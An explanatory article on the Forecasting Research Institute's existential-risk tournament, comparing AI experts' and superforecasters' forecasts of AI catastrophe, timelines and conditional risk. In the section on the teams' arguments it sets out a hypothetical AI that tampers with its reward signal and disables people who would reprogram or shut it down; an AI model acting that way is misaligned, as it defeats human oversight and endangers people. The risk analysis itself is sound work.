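Some risks last as long as a situation lasts. An asteroid is more likely to hit Earth in the next thousand years than in the next hundred, because there is more time for it to happen. Other risks come from a change, such as the first use of a new technology, and are mostly over once the change is complete. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated this distinction. The page calls the second kind "step risks" and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call them "transition risks".

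Under this view, the yearly risk is roughly the chance that advanced AI arrives in that year multiplied by the chance that its arrival ends in disaster. For example, someone would match the experts' medians if they were certain that advanced AI would arrive by 2100, gave its arrival a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and put the chance of arrival at 3% before 2031, 39% between 2031 and 2050, and 58% later. The superforecasters' rising extinction risk would also fit this view if they expected advanced AI to arrive later.

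A survey after the tournament provides a rough test. It asked participants to assume that AI able to cheaply replace human labour, or to transform the world to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070, and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Hadshar reports median estimates of 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200 for the experts, and 1% and 3% for the superforecasters.

The experts seem to have expected most of the danger to pass by 2100. Their answers imply a yearly risk of at least 0.08% before 2100 and about 0.01% in the 22nd century. The superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to last, since their implied yearly risk is about 0.02% in the 22nd century and averages between 0.01% and 0.03% before 2100, depending on how many years of exposure one counts. This test is crude because only 23 experts answered and the question covered extinction from any cause. Still,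 the experts' answers give some support to the one-time explanation, while the superforecasters' answers give little.

#### Expected safeguards

According to Hadshar's summary, participants who gave low forecasts argued that AI safety research would keep growing, that AI systems might help with it, and that government regulation would reduce the danger. Others replied that safety research was falling behind AI development and that regulation might fail. These arguments concern the overall level of risk more than its timing. For the yearly risk to fall after 2050, safeguards would have to improve faster than AI became more dangerous, mainly in the second half of the century.

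Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows how this could happen. Technology *A* sets the most that society could consume, and society consumes a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where β > α > 0. If society consumes as much as it can, *x* stays at 1 and the risk grows as technology advances. If society instead holds consumption steady, *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*A*, so the risk is proportional to *A*^(α−β) and falls because β is larger than α.

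As it gets richer, a society that chooses well will move closer to holding consumption steady. While people are poor, they accept dangerous technologies because extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

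The model does not predict when the yearly risk would start to fall, and it depends on governments responding sensibly to the danger. It does give anyone hopeful about the very long run a reason to expect the risk to fall eventually. If the yearly risk always stayed above some fixed level greater than zero, disaster would be certain in the end. At the experts' yearly extinction risk for 2051 to 2100, the chance of surviving would fall to one half after about 1,800 years.

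#### Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is

The average yearly risk can also fall even if the risk in each possible future stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that AI carries a 3% risk of catastrophe every year, and an 85% chance that it carries none. The average risk in the first year is 15% of 3%, or 0.45%. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI carries no risk, so the average risk for the next year is lower.

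| Years elapsed | Share of dangerous worlds among those without a catastrophe | Average yearly risk | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0.45% | 0% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 0.35% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 0.26% | 6.8% |
| 30 | 6.6% | 0.20% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 0.11% | 11.7% |

After 50 years the average yearly risk is a quarter of what it was, and the cumulative probability is about 12%. The risk in the dangerous worlds is still 3% a year. The average falls because an observer who had seen 50 years without a catastrophe would conclude that the world is probably one of the safe ones.

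Medical researchers know this effect well. Bartlett and colleagues describe an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene that gives them a constant death rate of 0.5 a year, while the others have a constant rate of 0.1. The death rate of the whole group starts at 0.3. After five years, only about 12% of the surviving patients in the untreated arm carry the gene, and the group's rate has dropped to about 0.15. Someone who did not know about the gene might think the patients were recovering.

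How fast the average yearly risk falls depends on how the forecaster's uncertainty is spread across possible values. Each value should be weighted by its probability, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains for the risk that a promised reward never arrives. The paper draws on a result by Sozou, in which the chance of no event after *t* years is 1/(1 + *kt*) if higher yearly risks are exponentially less likely than lower ones and the average is *k*. Setting *k* to 0.45%, as in the example above, gives a yearly risk of 0.37% after 50 years and a cumulative probability of 18%. The risk falls much more slowly than in that example because the danger is less concentrated in a few very dangerous worlds.

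A mixture of this kind can reproduce the experts' medians for catastrophe from 2030 on. If the probability is 0.35% by the end of 2030, as in their forecast, and from 2031 AI carries a risk of 1.5% a year in 18% of possible worlds and none in the rest, the cumulative probability is about 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The average yearly risk is lower after 2050 even though, in this example, nobody has made AI safer and no one-time danger has passed.

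Uncertainty about a constant risk can't explain the steep rise after 2030, though. Catastrophes would remove the more dangerous worlds faster, leaving a smaller share of them among the survivors, so the average yearly risk would be highest at the start. The low figures for the 2020s fit only if the danger begins or grows later, for instance because AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe don't exist yet.

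## How much of the gap comes from expected arrival dates of advanced AI

Expected arrival dates for advanced AI may explain much of the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of catastrophe by 2030, but they explain very little of the gap by 2100. The AI experts' median arrival date was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The two groups also seem to have disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

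### The 2022 timeline forecasts

One tournament question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given date, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Relying on Bostrom's verdict spared the organisers from having to define it. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

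| Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts of all kinds | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

A second question asked when the first "advanced AI" would appear. A single system had to meet all four of these criteria, and the public had to know about it:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine.
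- It answers questions from many fields of expertise with high competence.
- It does well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The superforecasters' median date for the arrival of advanced AI was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Participants also gave the years by which they thought it was 5% and 95% likely to have arrived. The median answers were 2035 and 2120 among superforecasters, and 2029 and 2100 among AI experts. Both groups expected advanced AI later than users of the public forecasting site Metaculus, whose median on the day the tournament closed was 2028 for a weaker set of criteria and 2040 for a stronger one.

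The groups were about as far apart on another milestone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, while the superforecasters expected this by 2050. Karger was struck by how much the groups agreed about AI progress, given how strongly they disagreed about its risks.

About 30 AI experts forecast the risk of catastrophe, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI and five answered the Bostrom question. Over four months of debate, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by about 40% on both questions. Among the AI experts, it rose by 35% for the date of advanced AI and tripled for the Bostrom question. Because only five experts answered the Bostrom question, one changed answer could cause a rise that large.

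Even so, the arrival forecasts match the timing of the risk forecasts fairly well. The next table sets the earlier division of catastrophe risk among the three periods beside the same division of the Bostrom forecasts. (Calculations from medians are again not the institute's own unless a source is named.)

| Group | Forecast | By 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Arrival of AGI | 1% | 26% | 73% |
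| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.5% | 34% | 66% |
| AI domain experts | Arrival of AGI | 10% | 43% | 47% |
| AI domain experts | AI catastrophe | 3% | 39% | 58% |

The experts' catastrophe risk comes somewhat later than their arrival dates for AGI, which is consistent with harm following arrival after a delay. Their arrival forecasts also help to explain why their yearly risk falls after 2050. In those forecasts, the chance of AGI arriving drops from 1.9 percentage points a year between 2031 and 2050 to 0.8 points a year afterwards, so a danger tied to its arrival would also become less likely in any given year. The superforecasters' chance of arrival stays at about one point a year in both periods, so arrival dates do not explain the small fall in their yearly risk of catastrophe.

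### Splitting the risk of catastrophe

If only AGI could cause an AI catastrophe, the chance of one by a given date would be the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe by date) = P(AGI by date) × P(catastrophe by date, given AGI by date)

Dividing a group's forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of arrival gives an estimate of the last term, the conditional risk. For the AI experts' 2050 forecasts, this is 5% divided by 46%, or 10.9%. The formula assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe only after advanced AI arrives. This is a simplification, since a weaker system might help someone make a biological weapon or contribute to a nuclear war.

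| By | Arrival: superforecasters | Arrival: AI experts | Ratio | Conditional risk: superforecasters | Conditional risk: AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 | 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 | 3.6% | 10.9% | 3.1 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 | 2.8% | 13.8% | 4.8 |

In each row, multiplying the two ratios gives the full gap between the groups' forecasts of catastrophe. The 35-fold gap for 2030 is 9 × 3.9, so arrival is the larger factor. The sevenfold gap for 2050 is 2.2 × 3.1, and the sixfold gap for 2100 is 1.2 × 4.8. Both groups thought AGI would probably arrive by 2100, so they had little room to disagree about its arrival, but they still differed almost fivefold on how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

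The same figures show what would happen if the superforecasters accepted one of the experts' views and kept their own on the other:

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters' median | With the experts' arrival forecast | With the experts' conditional risk | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 12% |

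If the superforecasters adopted the experts' expected arrival dates for advanced AI, their forecast of catastrophe by 2100 would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, while the gap between the two groups is nearly ten points. Adopting the experts' view of the danger instead would close more than four fifths of the gap. For 2030, neither change alone would raise the superforecasters' forecast much, because the experts' higher forecast depends on combining both views.

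For extinction, more of the gap comes from conditional risk. The same method splits the gap into an arrival-date factor multiplied by a conditional-risk factor: 9 × 22 for 2030, 2.2 × 16 for 2050 and 1.2 × 6.8 for 2100.

#### How far to trust the split

The result for 2030 depends heavily on the five AI experts who answered the Bostrom question. Their median was 9%, while the median for experts of all kinds was 3%. Using 3% instead, the gap in catastrophe forecasts for 2030 splits into a factor of 3 from arrival and a larger factor of 12 from conditional risk. The superforecasters' 1% is also uncertain, because many of them may have rounded up to it. If they believed 0.3%, then with the AI experts' 9% the factors would be about 30 for arrival and 1.2 for conditional risk. The only confident conclusion is that arrival matters more for 2030 than for later dates. The results for 2050 and 2100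 are firmer, because using the answers from all the experts barely changes them.

The split may also understate the importance of arrival dates, because an early arrival leaves more time for something to go wrong. Advanced AI arriving in 2046 would leave 54 years of exposure before 2100, compared with 40 years if it arrived in 2060. If advanced AI carried a small, steady yearly risk, this difference alone would make the conditional risk about 1.35 times as high for someone who expects the earlier date. Earlier dates would then explain a factor of about 1.6 in the 2100 forecasts (1.2 × 1.35), leaving a factor of about 3.6 for disagreement about the danger itself. The adjustment would be smaller if the danger were mostly over soon after arrival.

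If advanced AI arrives early, there could also be less time to develop safeguards. A forecaster might therefore give a high conditional risk partly because they expect advanced AI soon, but readers cannot tell from the medians how often this happened.

### The follow-up survey

The tournament included no questions about conditional risk, but 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered such questions in a follow-up survey. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people probably answered after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents worked alone and received no reward for accuracy.

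The survey defined two levels of AI:

- **AGI** meant AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree.
- **Transformative AI (TAI)** meant that the world economy, in some year, was more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. Comparing it with the previous peak rules out a rebound from a slump.

The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, so TAI is a demanding standard. The medians were:

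| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |

The last row comes from the tournament but includes only people who also took the survey. Both figures are lower than the medians for everyone in the tournament. In this smaller sample, the experts' forecast of AI extinction is 8.9 times the superforecasters'.

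In the AGI answers, the groups differ by a factor of 1.5 on arrival and 6 on conditional risk. The product is about 9, close to the gap in the last row. In the TAI answers, they differ by a factor of 3.9 on arrival and 3 on conditional risk. The product is about 12, with arrival contributing slightly more than conditional risk.

A good reason to give the AGI split more weight is that it covers more of the extinction risk both groups forecast. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, or 58% of their total for AI extinction. The experts' figures give 1.2%, or 60% of their total. The same calculation with TAI accounts for only 17% of the superforecasters' total and 23% of the experts'. Most of the extinction risk that both groups forecast is therefore in futures without TAI by 2070, which the TAI split doesn't cover.

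The full formula has a second term for those futures:

P(extinction) = P(TAI) × P(extinction, given TAI) + P(no TAI) × P(extinction, given no TAI)

Putting in the experts' answers gives 2% = 15% × 3% + 85% × *r*, so *r* is 1.8%. On these medians, the experts thought extinction was 1.8% likely without TAI by 2070 and 3% likely with it. Some risk should remain without TAI by 2070, because TAI might arrive between 2071 and 2100, and dangerous AI might never produce a year of record growth. But the two probabilities are so close that the arrival of TAI is a poor marker of when the danger begins.

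#### A mismatch between the questions

The conditional questions covered extinction from any cause, but the table's last row is about AI alone. Hadshar observes that the superforecasters' forecast of extinction more than quadruples, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assume AGI or TAI by 2070. Some of that rise could come from including other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters' median in the tournament for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%, with no assumption about AI. Their published medians therefore don't clearly show that assuming AGI made them more worried.

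Rounding could hide a real increase. If the superforecasters' considered answer to the conditional question was 0.5%, the groups' estimates of risk given AGI would differ twelvefold instead of sixfold.

For extinction by 2200, the experts' median was 2.3 times the superforecasters' given AGI and 1.7 times given TAI, compared with 6 and 3 times for extinction by 2100. Some of the disagreement about conditional risk may therefore be about timing.

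### Why the definition changes the answer

Arrival looks more important with TAI than with AGI because a stricter definition moves some of the disagreement from conditional risk to arrival. Suppose Maya and Leo both think there is an 80% chance that AI will pass a demanding set of tests by 2100. They also agree that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it takes over most work, and no risk otherwise. But Maya thinks AI that passes the tests has a 50% chance of going on to take over most work, while Leo thinks the chance is 5%.

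Maya's overall risk is 4% (80% × 50% × 10%), and Leo's is 0.4%. How their tenfold disagreement divides depends entirely on the meaning of "arrival":

| "Arrival" means | Maya: arrival | Leo: arrival | Maya: conditional risk | Leo: conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the tests | 80% | 80% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI takes over most work | 40% | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The choice of milestone changes what the two forecasters disagree about, even though their views stay the same. They agree about arrival and differ tenfold about the danger if the milestone is AI passing the tests, but the reverse is true if it is AI taking over work.

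The tournament's participants may have disagreed in a similar way. Experts and superforecasters were fairly close on when AI would pass tests or write bestsellers, but further apart on whether it would cause explosive economic growth. The AI experts' median probability of a year with 15% economic growth by 2100 was 25%, and the superforecasters' was 2.75%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this difference pointed to "a key mechanism underlying the differences in belief about risk". A person might expect AI to become very capable but think that businesses and governments will adopt it slowly and keep it under control. That person would give low probabilities to both explosive growth and catastrophe.

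This account is plausible, but the 25% comes from only five AI experts. When 23 AI experts were asked the same question in the follow-up survey, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters, so the large difference Karger described had almost disappeared.

The experts' conditional forecasts are also hard to explain if TAI simply means more powerful AI. They gave extinction a 6% chance after AGI and only 3% after TAI, although they thought TAI was less likely to arrive. One possible reason is that a year of 15% growth requires a working economy, and probably one in which people have kept AI useful to them. An AI that wiped out humanity soon after it was built might never produce that growth. With 23 respondents, the difference could also be due to chance.

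A later Forecasting Research Institute study, held in April and May 2023, allows a more direct comparison. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned that it would. Karger reports that the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Expectations about whether AI will reach that level by 2100 therefore explain none of the 250-fold gap in the risk estimates.

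The organisers chose these people because they disagreed about risk, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Yet the two sides agreed almost exactly on whether very capable AI will arrive this century, while holding opposite views of the danger. Karger suspects that they may have pictured different things when they read the definition. They could have agreed about AI's performance but disagreed about how much it would change the world.

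### Answers that contradict each other

The split also assumes that the groups had settled views about arrival. Some of their answers suggest otherwise.

The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in the survey. The 30 years between the dates explain only part of this difference, because their median for the Bostrom question was 20.5% for 2050, higher than their survey answer for 2070. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant between 2050 and 2100, their tournament answers imply about a 50% chance by 2070. For the AI experts, the same calculation gives about 69%, compared with 20% in the survey.

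The definitions may account for much of this. A philosopher might recognise AGI in a system too expensive or unreliable to replace human workers everywhere. The samples also differ, because most of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had never answered the Bostrom question. Those who had may have been more interested in AI, though the question was also among those randomly assigned to entrants.

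Changing the question lowered both groups' answers by a similar factor, between three and four, so the ratio between the groups hardly changes. The experts' probability of AGI by 2070 is about 1.4 times the superforecasters' on the Bostrom question and 1.5 times in the survey. The finding that the groups differed only modestly about AGI therefore holds, even though neither group's probability is reliable in itself.

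The answers about economic growth cannot be reconciled in this way. The survey asked for the chance of TAI by 2070, which it defined as a year of more than 15% growth. It also asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, which should be at least as high. All the groups gave lower medians for the later date:

| Group | Survey: TAI by 2070 | Survey: 15% growth by 2100 | Tournament: 15% growth by 2100 |
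|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% | 2.75% |
| AI domain experts | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Experts of all kinds | 16% | 10% | 16.9% |

Some respondents must have contradicted themselves. If everyone had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the median for the later date would have been at least as high too, so taking medians can't by itself have created this pattern. These respondents may have reacted to the words "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the definition, thinking of a technological revolution in one question and of economic statistics in the other.

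This makes the TAI split even less reliable. The experts' probability of explosive growth is 3.9 times the superforecasters' in the first column, 1.7 times in the second and 9 times in the third. Depending on the column, expected arrival dates account for a small part of the disagreement about extinction or for all of it.

A third contradiction appears in answers to the statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only 26% had given AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more. Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 61% and 36%. At least one superforecaster in ten and one expert in four therefore agreed with the statement but gave AGI less than an even chance of arising by 2070. These answers conflict unless those people put a lot of probability on 2071 and 2072.

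### Earlier dates from indirect questions

The institute also estimated timelines indirectly, by putting participants' forecasts of measurable trends, such as the price of computing, into two existing models of when transformative AI would arrive. Both models produced far earlier dates than the participants gave when asked directly.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the older model in 2020. It starts with a range of estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Cotra based these on "biological anchors", such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The model then calculates when a developer could afford that much computation, given trends in hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods.

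Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares Cotra's inputs with those drawn from about 31 superforecasters:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation needed for a given result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
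| Enough computation affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

The superforecasters expected training methods to improve faster than Cotra did, but they also expected spending to grow much more slowly, and the difference in spending affected the results most. With their inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI is about 2080 or 2090 (the institute's posts give both), compared with Cotra's 2020 median of 2050. The model still gives a 35% chance by 2070, far higher than the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when asked directly in the survey.

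The newer model came from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its "Direct Approach", released in May 2023, estimates the necessary computation from scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. Hadshar reports its results, this time with inputs from experts of all kinds as well, because too few AI experts had answered the relevant questions:

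| | Superforecasters | Experts of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of TAI in the model | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2070 in the model | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2070 when asked directly | 3.8% | 16% |

With Epoch's own default inputs, the median date was 2036.

These results don't prove that the participants contradicted themselves, because participants supplied only some of the models' inputs and, Hadshar thinks, would probably have rejected the models' assumptions. Both models treat enough computation as the main requirement for transformative AI. Many participants doubted this, and meeting the survey's standard of 15% economic growth would take much more than a capable system.

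In the Epoch model, the experts' probability of transformative AI by 2070 is only 1.2 times the superforecasters', while in their direct answers it is more than four times as high. Different expectations about spending and efficiency therefore account for little of the gap. Most of it must come from something the model holds fixed for both groups, such as whether more computation would be enough to produce powerful AI, or whether powerful AI would transform the economy.

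Several of the inputs are now out of date. According to the 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's dates now look about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but Epoch later estimated them at about 200%. The superforecasters' forecast, which covered only image classification, amounts to about 54% a year. An analyst who put Epoch's newer figures into an extended version of Cotra's model got a date of about 2030 for AGI.

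Updating the inputs would make the modelled arrival dates earlier for both groups. As both groups' probabilities of arrival by 2070 or 2100 approached 100%, the ratio between them would approach one. Any remaining gap in their forecasts of catastrophe by those dates would then come almost entirely from disagreement about what advanced AI would do after it arrived.

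## Why the two groups disagreed

Both groups thought advanced AI would probably arrive by 2100, so most of the gap in their forecasts for that date comes from different views of what it would do. In writing, they argued mainly about whether AI could kill so many people, whether it would have a reason to, whether its goals would match human ones, and whether people would hand it control. Four months of debate did not settle these questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other. The sides differed more about how quickly AI would come to dominate the world, and about how far to trust long chains of reasoning about unprecedented events.

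### What the teams argued

Hadshar collected the main arguments from the teams' written summaries and noted whether each came from the question on catastrophe or the one on extinction. The collection mixes superforecasters' arguments with experts' and doesn't record how many people held each view, so readers can't tell from it how much any one argument contributed to the gap.

People who gave high forecasts named engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanobots and attacks on supply chains as ways AI might kill on this scale. Some added that an AI able to improve itself could invent weapons nobody has imagined, and that one careless developer would be enough to create such a system. People who gave low forecasts answered that making a deadly pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. They expected the armed forces of the major powers to resist, and thought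 AI might also help defenders, for instance by making it easier to develop countermeasures to pathogens.

On extinction, one team thought the most common objection was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 people, twice the threshold, live in isolated tribes that don't need the outside world. A third team argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt them down, just as it would have no reason to exterminate the world's raccoons. These arguments have little bearing on the catastrophe question, because 800 million deaths could all happen in cities.

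Forecasters who argued that AI could cause extinction had to explain how it would kill people it had no reason to look for. Several suggested that these deaths would be a side effect of something the AI did for another reason. It might strip oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet to suit its computers, or turn all available matter into computing hardware. Any of these would also kill people in remote villages.

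The argument about remote populations probably explains little of the gap for 2100, because the two groups' medians imply similar chances that a catastrophe by then would end in extinction. It could explain more of the gap for 2030, for which those chances differ more.

On motive, some participants thought AI systems would bear people no ill will, would find them more useful alive, or would look for resources in space, where there are far more of them. The reply was that an AI could be dangerous without any ill will. One team's AI expert set out the reasoning:

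1. Developers train an AI to maximise a reward signal.
2. The AI finds that tampering with the signal costs less than doing the work that is supposed to earn it.
3. People who notice will want to reprogram the AI or switch it off, and the AI can foresee this.
4. It can protect its reward only by making sure that nobody can interfere.

This reasoning supports a forecast of catastrophe better than one of extinction, since the AI needs to disable only the people who could interfere with it. The same team also argued that the AI would seek ever more computing power to keep increasing its reward, and would eventually use up everything people need to live. This would cause extinction, but the argument assumes that the AI would seek reward without limit.

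The dispute about misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, was largely about whether safety research would keep up. Optimists said that forecasters tend to underestimate defensive measures and that AI systems could monitor one another. A pessimistic team cited a contest on the prediction site Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated AI progress in 2022 on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team admitted that this was an isolated example. Others argued that companies would put profit first, that people would dismiss the threat because it seemed strange, and that sudden progress might leave few chances to correct mistakes.

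Optimists expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. One argued that nuclear warfare already involves long delays, so faster decisions would add risk and bring no benefit. Pessimists replied that armed forces were already looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack, and that people would hand over other vital systems to AI for the sake of efficiency. These arguments matter mostly for forecasts of catastrophe rather than extinction, because a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions alive. They also don't require AI to be more intelligent than people, since a badly designed warning system could start a war.

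### Why the debate changed so few minds

The organisers offered payments for accuracy and prizes for good rationales. Even so, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence" over the four months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

This is odd if forecasters consider one another competent. Someone who learns that an equally careful person has studied the same material and reached a figure eight times higher should move at least part of the way toward it. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were instead looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. The risk of being embarrassingly and publicly wrong discourages forecasters from ignoring contrary evidence on a question that resolves next year, but not on one about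 2100.

They support this with the finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. If their worry came from a generally distorted view of AI, it should have affected their short-range forecasts too, but their forecasts were extreme only on questions whose results would come too late to correct them.

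The finding fits this explanation, but it would also fit a sincere and well-reasoned belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than today's systems. A person who believed this would have no reason to give unusual answers about the next two years. The evidence also concerns only one side, though superforecasters had no more feedback about 2100 than anyone else and were just as free to look for reasons to keep their forecasts. The explanation may account for the groups' failure to converge, but it doesn't show which group was wrong.

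### Other explanations

#### Who took part and who stayed

The experts were self-selected. The organisers advertised for them partly on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. The notice there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked applicants to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters were used to forecasting for months, but the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about these risks or unusually open to strange ideas.

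Selection of this kind could have raised the experts' median well above that of a random sample of AI researchers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' extinction forecasts roughly matched those in earlier surveys of experts, but those surveys may share the bias. A reader of Hadshar's post noted that only 17% of the researchers invited to a large 2022 survey replied, and people worried about AI may be more likely to reply. Comparing the first forecasts of the experts who dropped out with those of the experts who stayed would show whether dropout increased the bias.

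Selection can explain why the two groups started far apart, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stayed apart, unless the traits that made experts sign up also made them hard to persuade.

#### Estimates that participants saw first

The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from zero to 10%. The same reader suspected that the experts had anchored on these figures, starting from them and adjusting too little. The experts' medians for 2100 were on either side of 5%, at 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe.

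But the superforecasters saw the same list, and their median for extinction was 0.38%. Anchoring should have drawn the groups together, so it could explain the gap only if it affected experts much more than superforecasters. That is possible, but nobody has tested it. Anchoring may also have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest estimate a sensible person could give and were reluctant to exceed it.

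The list may have influenced people's methods as well as their numbers. One of its sources was a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split the danger into a series of steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. His first four probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14%, and the remaining steps brought the total down to 5%. A participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had reused Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers. He suspected that people who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%. Four steps at 50% always give about 6%, so two people could arrive at similar totals without much evidence.

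#### General pessimism

Forecasters who gave high probabilities for one threat tended to give high probabilities for the others. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect governments to respond to danger, and that these beliefs would affect every forecast. The correlation might also arise because forecasters use different numbers to express the same judgment. Someone who writes 1% for "very unlikely" will give higher forecasts for all the threats than someone who writes 0.01%.

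Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but that the difference was much greater for AI. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios for AI and nuclear extinction are nearly the same. Nuclear experts' median forecast for nuclear extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and AI experts' figure for AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Measured by ratio, the disagreement about AI extinction looks like one case of a wider pattern in which specialists worry more about their own subject than generalists do.

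Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI catastrophe than about catastrophe in general. Experts of all kinds put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at about twice the superforecasters' estimate, while AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at nearly six times the superforecasters' estimate. A more pessimistic view of the world could explain part of the gap on AI, but hardly all of it.

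#### Thin engagement

The blogger Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He thought that many participants had never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

Several participants described poor discussions. One said that only about a third of his group took part, and that a teammate believed extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered a forecast that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that many of his colleagues dismissed recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.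 His main success was with someone who thought AI could never understand cause and effect. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements instead of 59 questions. A fourth participant had a better experience and thought the best discussions came late.

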